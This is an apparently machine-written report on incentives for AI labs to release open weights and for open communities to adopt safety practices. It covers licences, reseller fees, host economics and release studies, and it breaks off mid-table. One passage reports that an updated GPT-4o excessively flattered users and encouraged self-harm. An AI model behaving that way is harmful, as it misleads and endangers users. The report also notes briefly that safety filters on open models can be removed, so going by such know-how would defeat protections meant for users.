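# Incentives for AI Labs to Share Technology and for Open Communities to Adopt Safety Practices

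## What labs can share, what communities can adopt, and how to judge an incentive

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A company or research group (a "lab") finds the weights by training the model on data, then decides how much of its work to publish. Some labs keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, while others put them online for free download, and other people alter, repackage and redistribute them. DeepSeek, a developer in Beijing, does both. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a policy the company published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for the two channels, so a model approved for the hosted service is not automatically approved for download.

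Labs choose which parts of their technology to give away. The people who adapt, host and maintain published models choose which safety and licensing practices to follow, and usually nobody can force them to follow any. An incentive is anything that changes the benefits or drawbacks of these choices, such as a grant, a lawsuit, a place in a public ranking or a payment company's refusal to do business.

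### What a lab can release

A lab can publish one part of an AI system and withhold another. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the technical components by what each one lets an outsider do. Labs can also share written material, including reports of what went wrong.

| Component | What users gain | What rivals gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model they can run, study and train further | A working product without the cost of training it |
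| Training data | A view of what the model learned from, including bias or illegal material | Raw material for a competing model |
| Training code and settings | The means to rebuild the model, given data and computers | A shortcut past the costly search for good settings |
| Research papers | An understanding of the methods | Ideas to copy |
| Test suites | A way to check a model again after changing it | A ready yardstick, but little help in building a model |
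| Safety filters | A starting point for their own safeguards | Savings on safety engineering |
| Incident reports | Warning of known faults | The same warning, and a view of the reporting firm's weak spots |

A lab gives away the most when it publishes a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the result is a file that anyone can copy. Using the weights also requires the architecture, which is the code that specifies the model's structure, and some inference code to run it. But outsiders can write the inference code, as Seger and colleagues point out, so a lab that publishes weights and architecture has in effect published a working model, though running the largest ones still takes a lot of hardware.

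Safety filters screen requests and answers but reveal little about how to build a powerful model. They also protect only people who want protection. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Some knowledge stays in the lab no matter what the lab publishes, because engineers carry it in their heads.

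### Degrees of openness

At the closed end, a lab sells access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request to the lab's computers and gets an answer. The customer never holds the weights, so the lab can watch for misuse, cut off an account, or inspect the data a customer wants to use to fine-tune the model (train it further for a special purpose).

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. Licences for such models range from ones that allow almost any use to ones that forbid specific harmful uses or require large resellers to make a separate agreement.

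Open-source AI is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private if the developer cannot share it. Few releases meet this standard, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases included the required information about training data.

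Governments have begun to use finer labels. On 29 May 2026, as the Open Source Initiative reported, digital ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies approved a shared vocabulary. The G7 document, which binds nobody, has four steps:

- "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use.
- "Open Weights AI" has the same contents under an open-source licence.
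- "Open Source AI" adds the training code and either the training data or, where the developer cannot share some of it, detailed information about it.
- "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes all the training data.

Common usage is looser. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight if the public can download its parameters, whatever the licence.

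A lab can also move along this range over time. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### The open communities and what others ask of them

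"Open communities" include several groups with different resources. Makers of derivative models fine-tune, merge or compress published weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone. Non-profit developers train models from scratch and publish nearly everything. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given at Harvard, names Ai2 with its OLMo models and EleutherAI with Pythia. Maintainers, often unpaid, look after the shared software that this work runs on. Hosts store and distribute the files.

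Hugging Face is the largest host of models. In a March 2026 survey of its own site, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and found that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. By August 2026 the site held 2.96 million public model repositories, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, and about 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 all-time downloads.

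Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub, lists fifteen practices for these people, along with the difficulties of each. Most of the practices fall under six headings.

Testing before release means trying to make a model misbehave. If the weights will be open, testing should include fine-tuning the model to do harm, because someone else will do this after release. Testing takes expertise and computing time. Risk documentation usually means a model card, which is published with the model and describes its uses, tests, limits and risks. Safeguards include filters and training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Use restrictions are licence terms that prohibit harmful applications. Normally, only the rights-holder or a delegated agent can enforce them.

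Vulnerability handling means giving outsiders a way to report faults, fixing them and telling users. An API provider can fix a fault for every customer at once, but with open weights a fix works only where downstream developers install it. Moderation falls to hosts, who can remove models built for abuse or review documents before an upload. Partnership on AI warns that review before upload is a poor fit for a field where people constantly revise and republish, and that it could turn a neutral host into a publisher.

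### Two decision rules

Writers on open-source software have often treated sharing as altruism. More recent economic work, including *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), treats it as a choice that a profit-seeking firm makes by degrees. A simple version of that choice applies to each component separately. A lab releases the component when

*G*₀ + *δG*₁ > *S* + *R* + *L*

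Here *G*₀ is the gain now, for example attention or free improvements from outsiders. *G*₁ is the later gain, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, discounts it for the wait. On the other side, *S* is lost sales, *R* is the profit the lab loses because the release helps rivals, and *L* is expected liability: the chance of a legal claim multiplied by its cost.

The terms are linked. Xu and colleagues model a developer whose customer builds a product on its model and may later switch to a newcomer's. Greater openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, which raises use now, but the published tools and configurations also make the newcomer's model easier to adapt later, so openness raises both *G*₀ and *R*. *R* stays above zero even when a lab publishes only part of its technology. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that partial openness still helps outside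 firms learn quickly and perhaps compete. *L* is the hardest term to estimate because, as Tse and colleagues note, it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

A community member's choice about a safety practice has a similar form. The person adopts it when

*B* + *W* + *qF* > *T* + *U*

*B* is the practice's own benefit to that person, *W* is any reward, *q* is the chance of a penalty for not adopting the practice, and *F* is the size of that penalty. *T* is the time and money the practice takes, and *U* is the value of the users who leave because the model has become slower, more restricted or more annoying.

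Suppose a volunteer values the hours a safety test takes at $600, expects to lose users worth $200 by running it, and values catching faults at $100. Running the test would leave the volunteer $700 worse off. A grant of $800 would change the decision. So would a host's threat to remove untested models, if the volunteer saw a 50% chance of removal and valued the loss at $1,600, because the expected loss would be $800. If the host carried out its threat only 5% of the time, the expected loss would be $80, and the volunteer would skip the test.

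Neither rule includes harm to strangers. That harm affects the decision only as far as the lab or volunteer cares about it, or a court, customer or host penalizes them for it. Most proposed incentives are meant to give it more weight.

### Few firms, many volunteers, and no recall

The two rules apply to very different groups. Few labs can train a leading model, and those that can have budgets, lawyers and managers who can bind the whole organisation. One decision at DeepSeek governs every model it publishes. Hugging Face's users live under many legal systems and have no common employer, so no single decision binds them all in the same way. A host has some authority, but it relies on user accounts, so it can govern people who upload models better than people who download them.

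How much it helps to persuade only some developers to adopt safety practices depends on the harm. It helps a lot with careless use by ordinary people, because the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads in Hugging Face's figures. It helps less with deliberate misuse, because even if every other developer is careful, one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, and people with no skill can then download the result.

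Labs also cannot recall weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own computers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but could not withdraw the copies already on other people's machines. Even a limited release can become impossible to reverse. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked them within about a week.

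A lab cannot undo an open release, so keeping a model closed while retaining the option to open it later has a value that the first rule leaves out. Suppose a lab thinks a release is equally likely to gain it $10 million or lose it $6 million. The average gain is $2 million, so the rule favours release. If a few months of restricted access would reveal whether the release would gain or lose money, the lab could release only in the good case, for an average gain of $5 million. Waiting is then better unless the delay costs more than $3 million. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) formalises this idea by counting the discounted value of choosing between open and closed again next period as part of a closed model's value.

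Delay can have serious drawbacks, though, because interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release. Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks. The argument for waiting also assumes that the lab would bear the $6 million loss, and the lab has much less reason to wait if people outside it would bear the loss instead.

### Three tests of evidence

Suppose a government pays labs to publish their test suites, and ten labs do so. If seven had already planned to, the payment caused only three to publish. Those three are the incentive's additionality, the part of a change that would not have happened without it. Additionality can be negative. In the theoretical model of Xu and colleagues, a subsidy for companies that build on a developer's model can, under some conditions, lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and to reduce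 openness. Nobody has yet measured this effect in a real programme, but it is a good reason to ask what a lab would have done unpaid before crediting the payment.

A written rule may also fail to change practice. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires products to display "Built with Llama", and the licence of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, requires the largest products that use it to show its name. Lambert observes that such branding terms "largely have never stuck". Researchers who looked only at licences could therefore wrongly conclude that most of these products display the label. Studies of AI safety practices are prone to the same mistake because documents are much easier to count than behaviour.

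The remaining possibility is displacement, in which the unwanted activity moves elsewhere. Partnership on AI warns that licences forbidding harmful uses may push people towards models with fewer restrictions, and so reduce the use of, and investment in, the safest ones, but it gives no measurement. To test this, a researcher would have to track which models the departing users took up, because the original model's records would show only that misuse had fallen.

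## Earning money from a model that is free to download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer charge every user for them, but it can still make money from the model. It can sell a complement, a product that sells better when the model is free. Nvidia, for example, gives models away to sell more of the chips that run them. A developer can also publish the weights under a reseller-fee licence, which lets most people use the model for free but requires large companies that sell access to it to negotiate a payment. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, added a reseller clause to its licence in July 2026, and Meta published a model on comparable terms in October.

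### Giving away one product to sell another

Economists made the complement argument for software long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why companies would pay programmers to write code that competitors could copy. One of their answers was that a company can give away a program and profit from the consulting or support its users need. The company gains only if this extra profit exceeds what it could have made by selling the program.

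Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur, made the same argument about prices in his essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002). When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of whatever goes with it, so cheaper flights to a city bring more guests to its hotels. A company therefore gains when the products that go with its own get cheaper. Spolsky used this to explain why IBM spent so much on free software. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and its clients needed consultants to make the software work.

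A company may also give a product away to protect a business it already has. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, revisits what the investor Bill Gurley wrote in 2011 about Google's Android phone system and Chrome browser. Google did not plan to profit from either. It wanted every layer of software between itself and the consumer to be free, so that no other company could block access to its search engine, and it paid phone makers to use Android. But Google did not open the code for search and advertising, where it made its money.

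Gurley thought the strategy was affordable because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. An extra copy of a model's weights is also cheap, but running the model is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most companies would have to rent computers to run it. The companies that rent out these computers therefore gain most directly from free weights.

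### What each firm sells beside its models

Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run models. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, if Nvidia's open Nemotron models lead to more hardware sales, the profit can cover the cost of developing them. Lambert adds that Nvidia learns what its customers will need from the next generation of chips. Nvidia benefits when any cloud company runs the models on Nvidia chips, so it has little reason to restrict who hosts them. It has put 19 of its models under OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models.

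IBM sells consulting and software. Its Granite models have at most 30 billion parameters, so many clients can run them on their own machines. RedMonk argues that clients who rely on Granite are more closely tied to IBM than those who use another firm's model.

Alibaba and Google rent out computers, and their models bring customers to their cloud businesses. But an open model runs just as well on a competitor's cloud. The blog Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) points out that Alibaba has at times offered the most advanced version of its Qwen model only on its own cloud.

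Meta makes its money from advertising in its apps. A good free model can improve those apps, and makes it harder for another company to charge Meta for technology it depends on. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reported that Meta also began selling developers access to its Muse Spark models in July 2026. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of one version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends running this model on two linked Apple Mac Studio computers and lists seven outside platforms that sell access to it. Much of the revenue from products and services used with the model will therefore go to Apple and those platforms.

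Mistral, a French developer, sells companies hosted access, customised models and help with running models on their own machines. It has no chip or advertising business to pay for training, so it relies on these services and its investors. Moonshot and Z.AI are in a similar position and sell access to their own models, including subscriptions for programmers. Lambert reports that demand for these subscriptions is very high even though the models are open. Most individual customers would rather pay for a cheap, working service than set up the model themselves.

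The firms differ in how much of the extra demand they can capture. Suppose a free model causes customers to spend an extra *D* dollars in the market for a firm's complement. The firm has a share *s* of that market and keeps a fraction *m* of its sales as profit. Training a model in order to give it away pays only if

*s* × *m* × *D* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of training. Take an invented cost of $2 billion. A chip maker with 80% of its market and a 70% profit margin would need the model to generate about $3.6 billion in extra chip spending. A cloud company with 20% of its market and a 30% margin would need about $33 billion in extra cloud spending. This is a good reason for a cloud company to keep its best model to itself, or to charge other clouds for hosting it.

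### Lambert's objection and the replies to it

Lambert argues that "Very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models." The benefit to its other products may have justified Meta's early Llama models, but that reasoning is hard to act on when staying competitive costs billions of dollars. Lambert finds one clear exception, Nvidia, and expects companies to become less open in the coming years. When analysts asked about open models in 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

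One reply is that a firm may have already built the model for another purpose, whereas the formula above charges the whole cost of training to the free release. Meta trained Muse Spark for its own apps and for paying developers, and would have spent that money anyway. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the open version is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released when Meta already had a newer version and a few days after it announced a much stronger closed model. The release only had to earn back the cost of the extra training and any sales it took from Meta's paid service. This reply applies to firms whose business needs a model anyway, but not to a start-up whose only product is the model.

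Start-ups can instead justify free releases by the attention they attract. Lambert agrees that releasing one good model can win a company many users without a marketing campaign or signed contracts. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to Interconnected. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, and the release of K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times* that July. The later models were also better, so openness does not fully explain this success. Investors who pay for training will also expect revenue eventually, especially since Moonshot is preparing to go public in Hong Kong.

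CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) relays a Chinese report that Moonshot passed that mark in early March, about a month after it released the open model K2.5. Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity. K2.5 had no reseller fee, so an open model can bring in substantial revenue through its developer's own service. But $100 million a year is small beside the billions that Lambert has in mind, and Moonshot has too few computers to serve everyone, so it paused new subscriptions after K3 came out.

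Lambert suggests building smaller models. A company that runs the same narrow task thousands of times could use a small model that is ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than the best closed ones. Such a model also costs far less to train, so modest income from a complementary product or service could pay for it. This may be the most realistic plan for firms like Mistral and IBM, but it does not fund the largest models. Developers other than Nvidia and state-supported Chinese firms need to earn something from the companies that resell those models if they want to keep publishing them.

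### What the licences require

When anyone can host a model, hosts collect revenue that its developer might have earned. A reseller-fee licence is meant to recover part of that revenue. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service from 16 July 2026 until 27 July, when it published the weights under a new licence. The licence, posted on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page at Hugging Face, lets anyone use, change and sell the model, subject to two conditions for large businesses. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, attached stricter conditions to its M3 model. Meta describes the terms of Muse Spark Open only as "limited commercial terms", but Lambert sets out the main ones.

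| | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may need a separate agreement | Companies that sell access to models, or have an affiliate that does | Anyone who uses M3 in a commercial product or service | Companies that deploy the model |
| Threshold | $20 million over any 12 consecutive months | $20 million a year | $20 million a month |
| Revenue that counts | All revenue of the company and its affiliates | Revenue of the products and services that use M3 | Revenue of the company's entire business |
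| Name that products must show | "Kimi K3", above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Built with MiniMax M3", for any commercial use | "Built with Muse" |

The K3 licence uses the figure of $20 million twice, which makes it easy to misread. A company that sells access to models needs an agreement once its whole group earns $20 million in a year. The monthly threshold of $20 million applies only to the duty to display the name, and it counts the revenue of the product in question. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares the licence with the earlier K2 licence, from July 2025, and shows that K2's had the display rule but no reseller clause.

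Interconnected calls the yearly threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Large companies outside that business get much better terms. A hospital chain with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without contacting Moonshot, because the licence exempts internal use. A bank can build K3 into a service for its customers if no company in its group sells access to models. An online retailer that also owns a cloud business cannot do the same with its shopping assistant. Once the group meets both conditions, it needs an agreement before any commercial use of K3 that isn't internal. It can avoid this requirement by buying access from Moonshot or a Moonshot-certified host, which gives hosts a reason to seek certification.

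MiniMax's licence for M3 covers all commercial products, not only resold access. A software firm that earns $25 million a year from a product built on M3 needs written permission, and a smaller one has to email MiniMax a notice. A giant company whose only product using M3 earns $5 million a year also has to send just the notice, because its other revenue does not count.

Meta's threshold, equivalent to $240 million a year, is the most generous to hosts. A host with $100 million in annual revenue would need an agreement for K3 but not for Muse Spark Open. The licence also permits internal research and applications. It imposes an acceptable-use policy, and Lambert notes that its terms extend to derivative models and even the model's outputs. That makes it unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open.

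An older clause in Meta's Llama licences applied to far fewer companies. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a company had to ask for permission only if its products had more than 700 million monthly users, counted once, in the month before Meta released the model. This shut out a few giant rivals and cost ordinary hosts nothing, whereas the 2026 thresholds are low enough to raise money from ordinary hosts too.

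### What hosts have agreed to pay

None of the three licences sets a price. The figure people associate with K3 comes from private negotiations. On 26 August 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) summarises the report and adds that the talks were at an early stage and might not produce an agreement. A deal could be the first large revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI firm and a major American cloud company.

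A longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), reports that the companies still disagreed about how to divide the revenue, who could see customer data, and how to audit the number of tokens, the small units of text by which hosts charge. The host counts the tokens itself, so a fee based on revenue is reliable only if the host's count is accurate.

Two hosts have publicly confirmed agreements. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced a revenue-sharing deal in July, and the chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement. Neither disclosed a percentage, according to a Reuters report of 7 August relayed in *Freemium Isn’t Free, Guy!* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026). So hosts have signed contracts because of the clause, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether any of them pays close to 30%.

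According to the same report, Alibaba intended to ask major commercial users of its next model, Qwen3.8 Max, for a share of their revenue, but had not yet decided how much. RedMonk later found that Alibaba had released a 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version with commercial restrictions. Meta similarly chose Apache 2.0 for the small Muse Glimmer and a restrictive licence for Muse Spark Open. People can run a small model on their own hardware, so there is little hosting revenue to share. Most users of a huge model have to go through a host, which the developer can ask for money.

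MiniMax sells some of its licences through a partner, Comfy. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* page offers professional users a fixed monthly price and large users a negotiated annual price, with no public list of rates. The page also covers MiniMax's music model, whose licence counts a company's total yearly revenue. MiniMax therefore measures the same $20 million differently for different models, so a business that uses both has to check each licence.

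### How high a fee can a host afford?

Suppose a host sells $100 million of access to a model each year and spends $70 million on computers, electricity and staff. With no fee, its profit is $30 million. A fee of 30% of sales would take all of that profit, while a fee of 10% would leave $20 million.

The host could try to pass the fee on to its customers. If it lost no business, it would have to raise its prices by about 43% under the 30% fee, or 11% under the 10% fee, to make $30 million again. Customers might not accept either increase if they could get a similar model elsewhere.

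The host could also switch to a model under a permissive licence. Suppose it kept 80% of its sales and its costs fell in proportion. It would then have $80 million in sales and $56 million in costs, leaving $24 million. That is more than the $20 million it would have left after paying a 10% fee, so it would refuse even the lower fee, and the developer would earn nothing from it. If the host kept only half its sales, switching would leave it with $15 million, so it would accept the 10% fee but still refuse 30%.

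In this simple model, the highest fee the host will pay is its profit margin multiplied by the share of sales it would lose by switching. It would pay up to 6% if it would lose a fifth of its sales, 15% if it would lose half, and 30% only if it would lose all of them. Moonshot's opening request makes sense for a host with much higher margins than this one, or for a model with no real substitute. It may also be a starting point for negotiation.

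Prices give a rough idea of how much hosts could pay Moonshot and still cover their costs. On the day Moonshot published the K3 weights, Willison found seven hosts offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host that paid Moonshot 30% of its revenue at those prices would have $2.10 and $10.50 left to cover its costs. Moonshot doesn't pay this fee, so it could undercut such a host even if its computers were no cheaper to run.

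Signing a contract may also create a legal risk for American hosts. Interconnected reports an argument by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that courts might treat a free download of weights as an exempt transfer of information, which the government would struggle to block. A paid agreement is clearly a business transaction, and if the United States put Moonshot on a sanctions list, hosts with contracts would have to stop dealing with it. In July 2026, the US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of a trade blacklist. A host that takes this risk seriously will want a lower fee or choose another model.

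### Earlier attempts at MongoDB and Elastic

Two database companies faced the same problem before AI developers did. One of them, MongoDB, gave away its database software and sold support and a hosted version, but cloud companies could sell hosted versions too. In October 2018 MongoDB changed its licence to require anyone who offered the software as a service to publish the code of the whole service, including its management tools. No large cloud company wanted to do this, so the practical choice was to pay MongoDB for a different licence or stop using its new code. Alibaba's cloud business signed an agreement with MongoDB in 2019. Amazon instead launched its own service, DocumentDB, which accepted the same commands as MongoDB.

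Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, dropped its permissive licence in early 2021. Amazon responded by developing the last permissively licensed version separately as OpenSearch. The licence change gave Elastic control over its new code but also led to a well-funded competitor. In 2024, Elastic again offered a standard open-source licence as an option.

AI developers have some protection against Amazon's second response. A company can improve old software a little at a time, but it cannot turn the weights of K2 into K3 without paying for a great deal of further training, so K3 faces little threat even though anyone can still use K2 under its old terms. But AI developers can lose customers more easily. Moving a large database to different software can take months, while a customer of a marketplace like OpenRouter can often change models by editing one setting. The most likely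 response to a fee is therefore to switch to another developer's model.

### Can a developer enforce the terms?

MongoDB and Elastic could rely on copyright, which clearly protects software code. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not cover them, a developer would have to argue that the host had accepted a contract, which could be difficult if the host got its copy from someone else.

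The terms of Muse Spark Open have not been tested in court. Lambert expects many companies to ignore them and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The display rules are widely ignored, which is a discouraging precedent, but fees may be easier to enforce because the companies that owe the most are easy to find. A large cloud company advertises the models it hosts, has lawyers who read licences, and would rather not be sued over one of its hundreds of products. A small host that passes the $20 million threshold without telling anyone is much harder to catch, and the K3 licence gives Moonshot no right to inspect the host's accounts.

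A developer can also press hosts to pay without going to court. It can certify the hosts that pay, which under the K3 licence frees their customers from the reseller and display rules. It can also delay publication. K3 was available only from Moonshot for 11 days, and RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, now more often for commercial reasons than for safety. A developer could offer paying hosts the next model before everyone else. Interest in a model peaks soon after release, so even a two-week head start could be worth paying for.

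### Do fees sustain openness or erode it?

The new terms from MiniMax and Meta are restrictive but still give more access than before. MiniMax's earlier M2.7 licence banned all commercial use without permission, and Meta had kept Muse Spark closed before publishing a version with a revenue threshold. Moonshot, however, became more restrictive when it moved from K2 to K3.

That does not prove that the licence terms led the developers to release their weights. Meta had promised to publish Muse Spark's weights before it released them, and might have done so under a permissive licence. Moonshot might have kept K3 closed if it could not charge hosts, or it might have used the K2 licence again. To find out, someone would need to see the developers' internal plans or find similar firms that had no way to charge.

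Fees alone are unlikely to pay for the largest models. At a 10% fee, a developer that spent $500 million on a model would need hosts to sell $5 billion of access to recover the cost. At 30%, they would need to sell about $1.7 billion. Interest in most models fades long before sales reach these levels, so fees are more likely to supplement a developer's own paid service than to replace it.

Fees also put some burden on people who will never pay them. The reseller clause in the K3 licence also covers derivative models, so if a volunteer fine-tunes K3 for a rare language, a large cloud company needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to the result. Catalogue descriptions may also steer businesses towards other models. On its model pages, NVIDIA describes *MiniMax-M3* as ready for non-commercial use, although the licence allows small businesses to use it if they send an email.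 It describes *Muse Glimmer*, which is under Apache 2.0, as fine for commercial use. Lambert thinks licences have not yet determined which models people adopt, but considers complicated ones an unnecessary risk for a developer trying to win users back.

The largest uncertainty is how long a developer can keep charging hosts. A host pays because it would lose customers if it switched to another model, but it would lose fewer as permissively licensed competitors improved. Nvidia has good reason to fund such competitors, because cheaper access to models increases demand for its chips.

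## Why developers open models when behind and close them when ahead

A host will pay for a model only while the free alternatives are worse. Similarly, if a developer's model is well ahead of everything people can download, customers have to pay to get anything as good, but keeping it closed protects very little if free models are as good or better. This suggests that developers will publish their models while they are catching up and stop once they are ahead. Meta and OpenAI have roughly followed this pattern, but several Chinese labs keep publishing models that are stronger than nearly all other open ones.

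### What a leader gives up and what a follower gains

Suppose the best free model would save a law firm $100,000 a year after the cost of running it, and a closed model would save $150,000 before the developer's fee. The firm would pay up to $50,000 a year for the closed model. If the developer published the weights, hosting companies would compete to offer the model for little more than the cost of running it, and the firm would keep most of that $50,000. So a developer that opens its model loses, for each customer, roughly the value of the model's lead over the best free one. This means a developer can trail several closed rivals and still have a lot to lose by opening its model.

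Now suppose another developer's model would save the firm only $95,000. The firm would not pay for it, so that developer loses no sale by publishing it. In practice, developers that are behind do have some sales to lose, but the demand for Chinese developers' programming subscriptions suggests that they keep many paying customers after publishing.

When a developer that is behind publishes its model, it also gains users who would never have tried its paid service. Some of them fine-tune the model, report faults or write software that runs it faster, and the developer can use this work in its next model. Hosting companies supply the computers that run the model. Meta lists seven outside software packages that can run Muse Spark Open, on chips from four manufacturers.

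A leader could get the same help, so the argument holds only if that help is worth less to a leader than the sales it would lose by opening its model. This is plausible for a firm that already has many users and engineers. Rivals would also learn more from the best model than from a weaker one. The premise about outside improvements is probably the weakest. If a volunteer publishes a better way to fine-tune Llama, Alibaba can read it as easily as Meta can, so Meta gains an advantage only from work specific to Llama.

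### Evidence from releases up to early 2024

*Open Sourcing GPTs*, by the economist Mahyar Habibi, tests the argument on 86 language models with known scores on MMLU, a widely used AI exam that covers many subjects and is scored out of 100. Habibi estimated that the chance of an open release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points a model scored relative to the best open model at the time. If a model level with the best open one had a 60% chance of open release, a model 20 points ahead would have a chance of about 40%.

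Once Habibi accounted for the lead, a model's absolute score made no detectable difference. This is what we would expect from the law firm example, since customers pay for the improvement over what they can get for free.

For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than others. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the three "Big Tech" firms in the data, were 21 points more likely to do so than other companies. The two effects roughly cancel, so these three were about as likely to open a model as universities and non-profits were.

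Habibi explains the Big Tech result with a theoretical model in which outsiders improve an open model and its owner then uses the improvements in its own products. A small firm has few products to improve, so it prefers to sell access. A firm that owned nearly all the products could improve the model by itself and would gain little from outsiders. Firms in between have the most reason to open their models. Habibi uses patent applications to argue that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group. Of the technology classes that include patent applications about generating language, IBM's applications cover about 25%, and Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's each cover 11% to 13%.

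Nobody has tested the upside-down U. Comparing three large firms with everyone else cannot show a curve, and small developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have few other products, have opened their best models. The evidence about leads is stronger, but it is only a correlation. A company that already plans to sell a model may spend more on training it, so the decision to stay closed would produce the lead. The data also cover only models with an MMLU score and classify every release as either open or closed.

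Habibi then tested whether openness brings outside help by comparing the GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had contributed code to language-model research with that of about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. After Meta released LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, the first group's contributions rose by 40% to 140% relative to the second group's, depending on the method and the time window. They dipped in the first week, perhaps because people were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks.

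It is hard to know how much of this increase LLaMA caused. Interest in language models was growing quickly in early 2023, and programmers outside AI are a poor basis for estimating what language-model researchers would have done without LLaMA. When Habibi used only data from before OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March, the increase was smaller but still clear. The study has no data on who used LLaMA, and Habibi acknowledges that these problems rule out strong causal claims. Public code contributions rose among academics but not measurably among researchers in companies. Even if LLaMA caused the whole increase, Meta would have shared the benefit with every other developer who could read the results.

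### When more openness stops attracting developers

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They fitted a structural model, a set of equations describing how people decide, to data from July 2023 to October 2025. For each month, they counted the developers on Hugging Face who built on each model.

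All 95 models have downloadable weights, so the study compares degrees of openness among models that are already open. Jamison and Yu gave each model a score of 0, ½ or 1 on six items: weights, licence, disclosure about training data, description of the architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running. The average is the openness index, *O*. Their adoption equation is

ln(*s* / *s*₀) = 11.111*q* + 6.453*O* − 14.923*qO* − 0.129*p* + other factors

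Here *s* is the share of developers who build on the model and *s*₀ is the share who build on none of the models. *q* is the model's quality on a benchmark index from 0 to 1, and *p* is its API price. The other factors include who made the model, the month, and how many developers built on it the month before.

The term with *qO* makes the effect of openness depend on quality. Adding a small amount of openness changes the left side by

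6.453 − 14.923*q*

for each unit added. A change from a custom licence to a standard open-source one adds half a mark on one of six items, or about 0.083 to the index. The equation then gives these results:

| Quality | Effect per unit of openness | Change in *s* / *s*₀ from the better licence |
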